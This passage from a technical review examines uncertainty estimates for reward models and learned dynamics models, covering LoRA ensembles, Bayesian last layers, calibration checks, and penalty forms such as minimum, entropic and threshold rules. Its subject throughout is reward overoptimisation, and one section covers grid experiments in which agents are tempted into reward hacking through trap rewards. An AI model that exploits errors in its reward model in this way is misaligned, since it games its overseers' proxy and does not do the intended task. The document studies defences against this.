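This noise doesn't average out over a training run, because the same five models score every response. Training a policy to maximise $r - \lambda u$ will also tend to favour responses whose uncertainty is underestimated because the five models happen to agree on them, just as it favours responses whose reward is overestimated.

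### Ensembles of low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the resources needed to train an ensemble whose members differ throughout the network. It freezes a large $d \times d$ weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times d$, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$. If $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold less than 1% as many numbers as $W$. Each ensemble member is a set of corrections to the same frozen model, so adding a member takes little storage, but scoring a response still takes one pass through the network per member.

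Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that different random starts left the members too similar to give a good uncertainty estimate. Their method, UP-RLHF, adds a term that pushes the members apart. It stacks the $A$ matrices of all $N$ members on top of each other. If the members are identical, the stack has rank $r$, meaning that only $r$ of its rows are independent. If they are all different, the rank can be as high as $Nr$. Maximising rank directly is computationally intractable, so UP-RLHF maximises a substitute:

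$$\frac{\lVert A \rVert_*}{\lVert A \rVert_F}$$

The numerator is the nuclear norm, the sum of the stack's singular values. The denominator is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing by it stops training from raising the ratio just by making the weights larger. For two members with one row each, the ratio is 1 if both rows are (1, 0) and about 1.41 if they are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

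UP-RLHF used five ensemble members and trained 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Zhai and colleagues measured how uncertainty changed as a policy moved away from its starting point. With an ordinary LoRA ensemble, uncertainty rose steeply up to a KL divergence of about 50, which made good responses hard to distinguish from those of policies that had moved too far. Uncertainty rose more gradually with the nuclear-norm term, but computing the singular values for that term makes training slower.

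The design has a weakness as an estimator of epistemic uncertainty. The loss compares the members' mean rewards for the preferred response and the other one, so two members could disagree about a training pair without raising the loss, as long as their average was right. The diversity term also acts on the weights, not the rewards. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how hard training pushes the members apart rather than from a lack of data.

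### Uncertainty from the last layer

Most reward models end in a linear layer, which computes the reward as $r = \theta^\top z$, where $z$ is the vector of features and $\theta$ a vector of weights. A Bayesian last layer treats the features as given and asks which weights are plausible in light of the comparisons. It starts from a normal prior with variance $1/c$ for each weight. The Laplace approximation then fits a normal distribution around the best weights, making it narrow in directions where changing the weights would quickly worsen the fit. The uncertainty of a reward is

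$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = cI + \sum w\,(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top$$

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, and $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses. The weight $w$ is $p(1-p)$ for predicted probability $p$, so comparisons with a predictable winner count for less. *RewardUQ* leaves out $w$ to make $H$ easier to update when new data arrives.

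Suppose there are two features, with $c = 1$ and no $w$. In each of 99 comparisons, the responses differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. Then $H$ is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1. A response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because the compared responses never differed in the second feature.

This estimate measures epistemic uncertainty. Without $w$, it doesn't depend on which responses won, so contradictory labels lower it as much as consistent ones. It also takes little compute. Hahami and colleagues count one pass through the network plus a multiplication whose compute grows with the square of the number of features. Its main weakness is that a bad response gets a low $u$ if the network gives it nearly the same features as a well-tested good one.

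Features that describe the prompt cause a subtler problem. Suppose that the second feature in the example records whether the question is about chemistry. Two responses to the same prompt share that feature, so it cancels in every comparison, however many chemistry questions the data contains. Responses with features (1, 1) and (3, 1) then have uncertainties of 1.00 and 1.04. Without the chemistry feature they would have 0.1 and 0.3, a threefold difference that is obscured by the uncertainty about the prompt. Subtracting the features of a reference response to the same prompt before computing $u$ would remove that uncertainty.

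Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a similar formula with a different matrix:

$$u = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = cI + \sum e_i e_i^\top$$

Here $e$ is the response's embedding (the features entering the last layer), and $b$ is a scaling constant. The sum runs over every response in the comparison data instead of over differences, so a prompt feature counts as familiar once the data contains it. But two nearly identical responses also add two large terms to $M$, even though comparing them gives almost no information about the weights. This $u$ is better read as a measure of how unfamiliar a response is, which is a form of epistemic uncertainty.

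A developer can add the estimate to any trained reward model and compute $M^{-1}$ once in advance. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the reward's error is at most $u$ plus a constant. The constant covers error in the features, which $u$ does not measure. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network.

To test the estimate, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model and then ran PPO with no KL penalty. $u$ rose as the gap between the two models' rewards widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, of roughly similar total size, did worse on a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, where its uncertainty did not rise steadily with the gap. Using five such models didn't help. The ensemble was also built on language models of a different size and source, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of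 the estimator. Both the gap and the uncertainty grow during training, so some of the match between them may reflect the policy's general drift. For a penalty to work, $u$ must also pick out the overrated responses among those the policy produces at a given point in training.

### Models that predict their own spread

A network can also output a spread directly. Dynamics models often predict a mean and a standard deviation for each component of the next state, and are trained to maximise the probability of the observed next states under the resulting normal distribution. The network learns a large standard deviation where its prediction errors are large. In a random environment, this mostly measures aleatoric uncertainty. The method requires almost no extra computation, but the standard deviation is itself a learned prediction, and far from the data, nothing in training prevents it from being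 small where the mean is badly wrong.

Ensembles of such models offer several choices of $u$, and Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) consider three in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose that two models predict means of 1 and 3 for the next state, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Estimate | What it uses | Value here |
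|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | each model's own spread | 0.5 |
| Largest difference between means | disagreement only | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the pooled prediction | both | 1.12 |

The first estimate would be the same whether the two models disagreed by 2 or by 200. But in a simulator with no randomness, a model's own spread can only reflect its own error, so this estimate still carries some information about epistemic uncertainty.

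Some reward models use the same idea and treat each reward as a draw from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the network predicts. As *RewardUQ* explains, the added noise pulls the predicted preference towards 50%. The predicted variance measures aleatoric uncertainty and is hard to learn from comparisons. For example, a 60% preference could come from a reward difference of 0.4 with no noise, or from a difference of about 0.8 with a total noise variance of 8. We cannot distinguish these cases from a single pair, so the estimate depends on what the network infers from other pairs.

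A network can instead predict quantiles, such as the value that the reward falls below 10% of the time. To learn this 10% quantile, quantile regression uses a loss that penalises an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction down to the right level. This basic version needs numerical ratings as targets, not just comparisons. Hahami and colleagues cite a reward model by Dorka (2024) that learns a whole distribution this way and optimises its lower quantiles. Quantiles can describe lopsided or two-peaked distributions, which a variance cannot. But they still describe the spread of outcomes in the data, so, like the variance head, they don't capture the model's uncertainty about inputs far from that data.

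### Disagreement among annotators

If several annotators judge the same pair of responses, their disagreement measures aleatoric uncertainty without a model. When a share $q$ prefers response A, the variance of a single label is $q(1-q)$. Each additional annotator means one more judgement to collect, and a few annotators give only a rough estimate of $q$. With five annotators and a true share of 60%, the observed share has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

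Disagreement between annotators would be a poor penalty. It is highest for questions on which people genuinely differ in opinion, so it would steer a policy away from contested subjects rather than unfamiliar ones. It is also available only for pairs of responses that people have labelled, whereas the policy keeps producing new responses.

The information is more useful when training the reward model. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual method gives the same label to a response that annotators would prefer 51% of the time and one they would prefer 99% of the time. They recommend keeping the percentages as labels and training with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted and actual values. If an AI model does the labelling, the developer can ask it for its confidence.

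### Putting the models on a common scale

A developer has to make sure that the rewards from an ensemble's members are comparable before comparing them. The Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between rewards, so each member may add a different constant to all its rewards for a prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that these differing constants make the minimum or median over members meaningless.

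It also distorts the standard deviation. In the table, model 1's reward is 3 points higher for response A than for response B, and model 2's is 1 point higher for B. The last two columns add 10 to both of model 2's rewards, which doesn't change the difference between them.

| | A | B | A, after the shift | B, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Model 2 | −6 | −5 | 4 | 5 |
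| Mean | −1.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Minimum | −6 | −5 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean − standard deviation | −7.9 | −6.0 | 2.8 | −1.0 |

A's mean is 1 point higher than B's in both cases. A's minimum and penalised mean are lower than B's before the shift and higher after it, so with either of these measures, the response the policy learns to give depends on an arbitrary constant.

Eisenstein and colleagues remove most of the ambiguity by adding a small term to the training loss:

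$$\eta\,\left(r(y^+) + r(y^-)\right)^2$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses and $\eta$ is a small positive number. The term is smallest when the two rewards add up to zero, so every member centres its rewards at about the same place. *RewardUQ* uses the same correction and describes it as crucial but often overlooked. Because the term acts only on training pairs, it is worth checking the result on new prompts. One can score several responses to each prompt and compare the members' averages. If the averages still differ, subtracting each member's average for the prompt will line them up. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses don't have the problem, because the ratings fix the level.

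Reward models can differ by a constant for each prompt. Zhai and colleagues observed that they also differ in the overall size of their rewards, and a member with larger rewards will dominate the ensemble's standard deviation.

### Comparing the estimate with actual error

The most important check is whether $u$ is larger where the estimated reward is less accurate. This requires true rewards, which human comparisons don't provide directly. In an early test, Gleave and Irving therefore built an artificial annotator by training a model on all the available human comparisons of summaries and treating its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then drew labels from those probabilities, trained an ensemble on a subset, and measured how far the ensemble's predictions were from the truth on each pair. The uncertainty estimate was the variance of the members' predicted probabilities.

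The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. Training the members on bootstrap samples made no significant difference. In a separate test on human labels, they used the ensemble's variance to choose 4,096 comparisons to label, but the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. They concluded that the uncertainty estimates were poor, and suspected that the members were too alike because all came from one pretrained model. The largest model had about 1.3 billion parameters and the only task was summarisation, so the results may not hold for larger models or other tasks.

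Noise from having too few members explains only part of this result. Going from 3 members to 42 cuts the relative error of the variance from 100% to 22%, yet the correlation improved by only 0.11. Even a perfect estimate of the uncertainty would not reach a correlation of 1 with the size of the error, because a very uncertain reward can be nearly right by luck. If errors are normal, $u$ is exactly their standard deviation, and the logarithm of $u$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 across responses, the correlation would be only about 0.4. The highest correlation Gleave and Irving could have found depends on how much the true uncertainty varied between their pairs. A more informative test is to sort responses into groups by $u$ and compare the average squared error of each group with its average $u^2$.

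The test data also has to resemble what the policy will produce. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, varying only the random seeds. On held-out data of the same kind as the training data, accuracy hardly differed among the 25, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when they used one of the models to choose or train responses, the others often scored those responses very differently. In the summarisation task, the models agreed less as reinforcement learning went on, and agreement fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak.

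The models disagree more on unfamiliar responses, as they should if their disagreement is to measure uncertainty. Checking the estimate on ordinary held-out data is therefore a poor test of how well it works on those responses. A better test set would include responses from several stages of a trial PPO run, with true rewards from people or a gold model, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

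### Checking calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among pairs for which it gives the first response an 80% chance, the first response should win about 80% of the time. The usual measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gaps:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{observed frequency in } b - \text{average prediction in } b\right|$$

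where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall into bin $b$. A low error here is no evidence that $u$ is any good. Gleave and Irving's ensembles had well-calibrated probabilities, although their uncertainty only weakly tracked their errors.

Published calibration errors are not always comparable. Zhai and colleagues report errors between 0.48 and 0.52 for reward models with accuracies around 70%. By the usual definition, a model with that accuracy would score 0.3 even if it were always completely certain. They sort pairs of responses into bins by the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If that difference keeps its sign, nearly every bin contains only correct or only incorrect predictions, and the result no longer measures calibration. The reported improvement from 0.496 to 0.485 on the larger model is therefore weak evidence that the nuclear-norm term improves calibration.

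To test $u$ itself, *RewardUQ* turns it into an interval, $r \pm ku$, and derives bounds on the probability of each preference. Suppose that responses A and B have rewards of 1 and 0, that $u$ is 0.25 for both, and that $k = 2$. Their intervals run from 0.5 to 1.5 and from −0.5 to 0.5. The top of A's interval and the bottom of B's give an upper bound of 88% on the chance that A wins, while the bottom of A's and the top of B's give a lower bound of 50%. The bounds fail when observed frequencies fall outside them. Because the test counts only these failures, extremely wide intervals pass it, so it must be combined with a measure of whether the intervals are narrow enough to be useful.

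For dynamics models, the equivalent check is to find where each true next state falls within the predicted distribution. If the model is calibrated, a tenth of the true values lie below its 10% quantile, a fifth below its 20% quantile, and so on. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest departure from this pattern, so 0 is perfect. Benechehab and colleagues applied it to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. On data from a half-trained policy, the statistic was 0.233 for an ensemble, 0.117 for a single network, and 0.056 for an autoregressive network, which predicts each component of the next state from the ones before it.

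The true values clustered near the middle of the ensemble's predicted ranges, so the ensemble overestimated its own error. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that it counted some error twice, because each member's standard deviation already covered that member's error and pooling the members added their disagreement. A smaller penalty strength would correct the overestimate if it were the same in every state, but an overestimate that varied between states would distort the penalty at any strength.

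Agents trained inside these models, with the uncertainty subtracted from the reward, earned higher returns on this dataset when the model was better calibrated. But the comparison covered only three types of model, with three runs of each, and three items fall into a given order by chance one time in six. On data from a random policy, the ensemble and the autoregressive network led to nearly equal returns despite different calibration. The autoregressive network was also much worse calibrated than the ensemble when predicting ten steps ahead on that data, so good calibration one step ahead does not guarantee good calibration over longer predictions.

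### What decided the ranking in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* compares four uncertainty estimators for reward models on the same tests: 20 small networks on frozen features, eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian last layer. The dropout version infers rewards from a policy trained directly on the comparisons. The experiments used three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each, and evaluated the results on RewardBench, a standard test set of response pairs. The underlying language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though the LoRA and dropout versions were tested only up to 4 billion because of the compute they required. Some of these language models were general-purpose, and others had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

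The ranking score counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. With $T$ correct and $F$ incorrect predictions, of which $C_T$ and $C_F$ are confident, the score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}$$

The score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises confidence in incorrect ones. The factor 0.2 is a compromise between 0, at which the score would not depend on overall accuracy, and 1, at which it would count every confident prediction equally.

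The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. The two methods that rely on frozen features, the small networks and the Bayesian last layer, did much better when the language model had already been trained as a reward model. When they started from a general-purpose model, they fell behind LoRA and dropout, which can adapt the features during training. The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but the small networks beat it on one of the three datasets. Gains diminished as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

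Small differences in the score are hard to interpret because it can favour a model whose uncertainty estimate is uninformative. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right and is confident about 400 of the correct predictions and 50 of the incorrect ones. Its confidence is informative, and it scores 0.34. A model with the same accuracy and $u = 0$ everywhere would be confident about every prediction and score 0.40. The paper partly guards against this by rejecting settings with poor calibration before ranking the rest, but the ranking still reflects accuracy and confidence as well as the quality of $u$.

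The experiments also don't include reinforcement learning. The response pairs in RewardBench don't come from policies trained against the reward models under test, so the ranking doesn't show which estimator would best detect the errors that such a policy finds.

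## Choosing the form of the penalty

An ensemble gives each response or action several scores, which must be combined into a single number for the agent to maximise. The most familiar method is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. The alternatives also lower the reward when the ensemble's members disagree, but by different amounts, and they sometimes rank the same options differently.

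Suppose that ten reward models score two responses to the same prompt. Eight of them give the first response 2 and the other two give it −1, perhaps because only those two have learned to recognise an invented citation. These scores have a mean of 1.4, a variance of 1.44 and a standard deviation of 1.2. All ten models give the second response 0.9. An agent that maximises the mean picks the first response, despite the suspect citation. The table shows what the other rules do, with $\bar r$ for the mean and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation.

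| Form | Reward | Suspect response | Safe response wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | $\bar r - \lambda\sigma$ | 0.20 at λ = 1 | λ > 0.42 |
| Variance | $\bar r - \lambda\sigma^2$ | −0.04 at λ = 1 | λ > 0.35 |
| Minimum | lowest score | −1 | always |
| Low quantile | score at the lowest share $q$ | −1 at q = 10% | q < 20% |
| Entropic | $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$ | 0.43 at β = 1 | β < 1.85 |
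| Threshold | $\bar r$ if $\sigma \le t$, otherwise reject | rejected at t = 1 | t < 1.2 |
| Shrinking factor | $\bar r/(1+\lambda\sigma)$ | 0.64 at λ = 1 | λ > 0.46 |

The variance here is the sum of squared deviations divided by the number of members, as in Coste and colleagues' paper. Hahami and colleagues divide by one less than the number of members, which gives a variance of 1.6 and moves the first two switching points to 0.40 and 0.31.

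### Standard deviation or variance

The standard deviation has the same units as the reward. If every score in the example doubles, the gap between the means and the standard deviation both double, so the safe response still wins from λ = 0.42. The variance quadruples, so the switching point under a variance penalty falls from 0.35 to 0.17. A λ tuned for the variance penalty on one reward model would therefore be twice as strong as intended on another that ranks responses identically but gives scores twice as large.

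Dividing the uncertainty by a typical value solves part of this problem. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) tests a penalty of λ times the uncertainty divided by its average over the dataset, which makes λ more comparable between datasets. But λ is then in units of reward, so it still has to double when the rewards double.

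One argument for the standard deviation comes from confidence bounds. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, consider $K$ candidate responses, each with $n$ independent human ratings. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true mean rating of every candidate is at least its observed mean minus a multiple of

$$\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n}}$$

and a smaller term that is the same for all candidates. Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidate's ratings. Picking the candidate with the highest lower bound therefore amounts to subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation. The argument needs independent ratings, which the members of an ensemble do not provide, because they share training data and often a pretrained model. Zou and colleagues accordingly do not claim the guarantee for scores from reward models.

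In a second argument, an adversary may change how much each member's score counts. If the average squared relative change in the weights can be at most $\rho$, the lowest mean the adversary can reach is $\bar r - \sqrt\rho\,\sigma$, provided this requires no negative weights. So $\lambda = \sqrt\rho$. In the example, λ = 2 moves all the weight to the two low scores and gives −1. A larger λ gives a reward below −1, which no reweighting of these ten scores can produce.

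The variance form follows if the adversary has no fixed budget and instead minimises the mean plus $c$ times the average squared change. Lowering the mean by $s$ standard deviations then adds $cs^2$ to this objective. The adversary does best at $s = \sigma/(2c)$, and the net reduction is $\sigma^2/(4c)$, a variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(4c)$. The adversary makes larger changes where there is more disagreement, so the variance form gives small penalties for small disagreements and large penalties for large ones. At $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.01 for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 9 for a standard deviation of 3.

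When λ is large, both the variance and the standard deviation penalty can rank a response below one that every member scores lower. Suppose that five members give response A a score of 2 and five give it 4, while all ten give response B a score of 0. A's mean is 3 and both its variance and its standard deviation are 1, so either penalty ranks B above A once λ exceeds 3, even though every member scores A at least 2 points higher. The minimum, the quantile and the entropic form cannot produce this error, because none of them can fall when every member's score rises.

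### The minimum and low quantiles

Coste and colleagues explain that, with the minimum, the policy gains nothing by exploiting an error in some members as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the reward. The minimum also has no λ to tune, though they note that such a cautious rule can reduce performance.

When the penalty comes from taking the lowest score in an ensemble, the number of members largely determines how strongly disagreement is penalised, as λ does elsewhere. This is the optimiser's curse in reverse. With independent, normally distributed scores, the lowest of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 500 about 3.0. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use a standard approximation to show that taking the minimum is similar to subtracting a multiple of the standard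 deviation that depends on the size of the ensemble.

Adding members to an ensemble normally makes its estimate more precise, but when the reward is the minimum of the members' scores, it also makes the penalty harsher. In a small ensemble, the minimum depends heavily on chance. If each member independently has a 20% chance of giving a suspect response −1, at least one member does so 49% of the time in an ensemble of three and 89% of the time in an ensemble of ten.

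A quantile avoids the first problem, because the value it estimates does not change as the ensemble grows. For a normal distribution, the 10% quantile is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. But ten scores are too few to estimate it well. In the example, the quantile jumps from −1 to 2 as $q$ passes 20%, so a small change in $q$ reverses the choice. Quantiles are better suited to reward models that learn a whole distribution, such as the one by Dorka mentioned earlier.

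Averaging the scores below the quantile gives a smoother rule, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The lower half of the suspect response's scores averages 0.8, just below the safe response's 0.9. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for distributions with heavy tails, where the entropic form becomes unstable.

### The entropic form

Hahami and colleagues derive the entropic form from another adversary, who pays for changing the distribution of scores by its KL divergence from the original. Let $p_k$ be the original weight of member $k$, which is one tenth in the example, and $q_k$ the weight that the adversary chooses. The penalised reward is

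$$\tilde r = \min_q \left\{\sum_k q_k r_k + \beta\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}\right\}$$

The first sum is the mean reward under the new weights, and the second is the KL divergence. The coefficient $\beta$ is the adversary's penalty per unit of divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ means a stronger adversary.

To find the minimum, add a multiplier $m$ for the condition that the weights sum to one, and set the derivative for each $q_k$ to zero:

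$$r_k + \beta\left(\log\frac{q_k}{p_k} + 1\right) - m = 0$$

This gives weights proportional to $p_k e^{-r_k/\beta}$, so low scores gain weight at the expense of high ones. Call the sum of these terms $C$. Then $\log(q_k/p_k) = -r_k/\beta - \log C$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reward terms and leaves

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log C = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

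At β = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two low scores from 20% to 83%, which lowers the mean from 1.4 to −0.50. Adding the penalty of 0.93 for changing the weights gives a total of 0.43.

The mean and the minimum are the two extremes of this formula. As $\beta$ grows, any change of weights becomes too expensive and the result approaches the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest scores at almost no cost, and the result approaches the minimum. In between, expanding the logarithm gives

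$$\tilde r = \bar r - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, a measure of lopsidedness. For a normal distribution every term after the variance is zero. The variance penalty is then exact, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

For other distributions that penalty is only a shortcut. The suspect response's scores are far from normal, and the shortcut errs in both directions.

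| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Entropic form | Variance shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | −0.52 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

At moderate β, the shortcut penalises too little because it leaves out the long lower tail. At β = 0.1, the shortcut gives −5.8, which is far below every member's score and six standard deviations below the mean. The entropic form cannot fall below the lowest member's score.

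Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as a default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives poor estimates of the later terms and because, at small β, one unusually low score can dominate the exact formula. The exact formula also tends to be slightly too lenient when it uses a sample of scores instead of the full distribution. These objections are fair, but the shortcut also performs worst at small β. For ten normally distributed scores, it typically gives a value below the lowest score once the standard deviation σ exceeds about 3β (0.31 when β = 0.1).

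For simplicity, the paper also sets the adversary's penalty coefficient equal to the policy's KL penalty coefficient. This gives $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, so developers have one fewer setting to tune. The paper reports no experiments to support this choice. A policy trained with a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, and when the coefficients are equal, this multiplier is the harmonic mean of those that the individual members would give. At β = 1, eight members would multiply the suspect response's probability by 7.4 and two would multiply it by 0.37. The harmonic mean is 1.5, whereas the ordinary mean, which corresponds to the optimistic version of the formula, is 6.0.

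Zou and colleagues tested the entropic form with human raters. Their method picks the response with the highest entropic value from a fixed set of candidates, and annotators who played no part in the selection then rate it. The average rating was 7.84, compared with 7.56 for picking the response with the highest mean. On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, the ratings were 8.18 and 7.62 respectively. A variant scored higher overall, at 8.08. It picks the candidate with the lowest standard deviation among those whose entropic value is close to the best, so disagreement serves mainly as a tie-breaker.

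The spread in these experiments represents disagreement between people, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Penalising it makes sense for Zou and colleagues because they want answers that few people dislike. The results are weaker evidence about epistemic uncertainty. The rival methods also differed from Zou and colleagues' method in more than the penalty formula.

### Ending the episode at a threshold

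A threshold sorts options into two groups, acceptable and unacceptable. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses one to divide state-action pairs into known ones, where a learned dynamics model is accurate enough, and unknown ones. After an unknown pair, the simulated agent moves to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. With κ = 1 and a discount factor γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty is 99.

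In theory, a state-action pair is known if the predicted probabilities of the next state are guaranteed to be within a set distance of the true ones. Nobody can check that directly, so the practical test uses an ensemble of models. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a pair as unknown if the next states predicted by any two members are too far apart.

*MOReL*'s construction comes with a guarantee. If $\kappa$ is the largest possible reward $R$, and $\alpha$ is the largest error in the transition probabilities of known pairs, a policy's return in the penalised model exceeds its true return by at most

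$$\frac{2\gamma R\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

plus a term for errors in the starting state. The penalised model is therefore a nearly safe place to compare policies if $\alpha$ is tiny. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, an α of 0.0001 gives a bound of about 2, but an α of 0.01 gives 198, when returns can only range from −100 to 100.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts this threshold approach with MOPO, an algorithm that subtracts a penalty at each step and lets the simulation continue. A threshold can work with a less precise uncertainty estimate, because the estimate only has to place each state-action pair on the correct side. But an agent receives no penalty for uncertainty just below the threshold, so it has no incentive to stay well below it.

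What happens after the cut-off matters as much as where it falls. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops the simulation and counts all future rewards as zero. This penalises the agent only if its future rewards would have totalled more than zero. In a maze where every step gives a reward of −0.1, an agent that expects to wander for a long time could avoid losing up to 10 points by entering an uncertain state and ending the episode. A negative reward in HALT prevents this if it is no higher than the lowest reward the environment can give.

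Ni and colleagues also stop simulations when uncertainty is high, but they keep the estimated value of continuing from that point. Their method therefore has no penalty and uses the uncertainty threshold only to avoid relying on bad predictions. They set the threshold at a quantile of the uncertainties found in the dataset, so the units of the uncertainty estimate don't matter.

One version of Zou and colleagues' method for language models also uses a threshold. It excludes responses whose mean exceeds their entropic value by more than a set amount, then picks the best of the rest. At β = 1, this gap is 0.97 for the suspect response and zero for the safe one. If no response passes, the method picks from all of them.

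### Shrinking the reward

Dividing by $1+\lambda\sigma$ lowers a positive reward without making it negative. Shrinking uncertain estimates has a good statistical justification. When true values have mean 0 and variance 1, the formula for normal errors given earlier shows that the average true value for a given score is the score divided by $1+\sigma^2$. An agent that maximises this average makes the best use of its information, with no added pessimism.

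The formula shrinks scores towards zero only because zero is the average true value. Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero, so shrinking them directly can badly distort the penalty. Adding 10 to every score in the example leaves the differences between scores unchanged, but it lowers the λ at which the safe response wins from 0.46 to 0.04. Subtracting 2 from every score is worse, because the suspect response's mean becomes −0.6 and dividing by 2.2 raises it to −0.27, which turns the penalty for uncertainty into a bonus. A developer can avoid both problems by shrinking the difference between the score and a typical reward for the same prompt.

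The convenient zero matters in a related method by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They leave the reward alone and multiply the KL penalty by its variance, so that the policy pays more for moving towards uncertain responses. They give the best policy as the reference policy multiplied by

$$\exp\left(\frac{r}{\beta\sigma^2}\right)$$

which amounts to dividing each reward by its variance. This formula leaves out a term. The condition that probabilities sum to one puts a constant $m$ into the solution, so the exponent should contain $r - m$ in place of $r$. When σ² differs between responses, rescaling the probabilities cannot remove $m$. With it restored, the method compares each reward with a baseline for the prompt, and adding 10 to every reward has no effect.

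In a simulation with three options, Banerjee and colleagues found that accounting for variance cut the chance of ending up with a policy worse than the starting one from 39% to 0.15%. The worst option was also the most uncertain, which is the most favourable case for methods that penalise variance.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by a combination of two uncertainties:

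$$\frac{\bar Q}{1+\lambda(w_m\sigma_m + w_h\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the mean estimate of the return that follows an action, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among five such estimates, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among three simulated annotators about the reward. The main experiments use λ = 2 and weights of 0.5. Singha argues that subtraction can cancel a positive reward and that exponential decay suppresses uncertain rewards so strongly that little signal remains for learning. The reciprocal falls more gradually.

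Most of the tests used small grids, where the agent earns 10 for reaching a goal but can collect a deceptive reward of 4 in trap squares. On a 10 by 10 grid with three traps, the method made 274 trap visits over the last 100 episodes, 94% fewer than the 4,290 of a standard deep Q-learning agent. On a 6 by 6 grid, the baseline made 16 trap visits. Using only the disagreement between value estimates reduced this to 4, using only the annotators reduced it to 9, and using both reduced it to about zero.

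The annotators made the problem much easier than it would be in practice. Each one gave the true reward plus random noise, and for one of them the noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 in traps and 0.2 elsewhere. This made $\sigma_h$ high in the traps by design. Real annotators who fall for the same trick would agree with one another, so their $\sigma_h$ would be low.

It is also unclear how well the agent did its actual task. On the small grid its reported true return was −4.0, which an agent gets by walking for all 40 permitted steps, at −0.1 each, without reaching the goal. The paper gives the gap between this and the observed return of 9.1 as 3.2, but the difference is 13.1.

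Singha also ran the method on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d. In Walker2d its return stayed near 110, while standard agents reached about 350. Singha takes 110 as the return of a stable walk and treats the higher returns as exploitation, so a policy that earned more by simply walking better would also have counted as exploitation.

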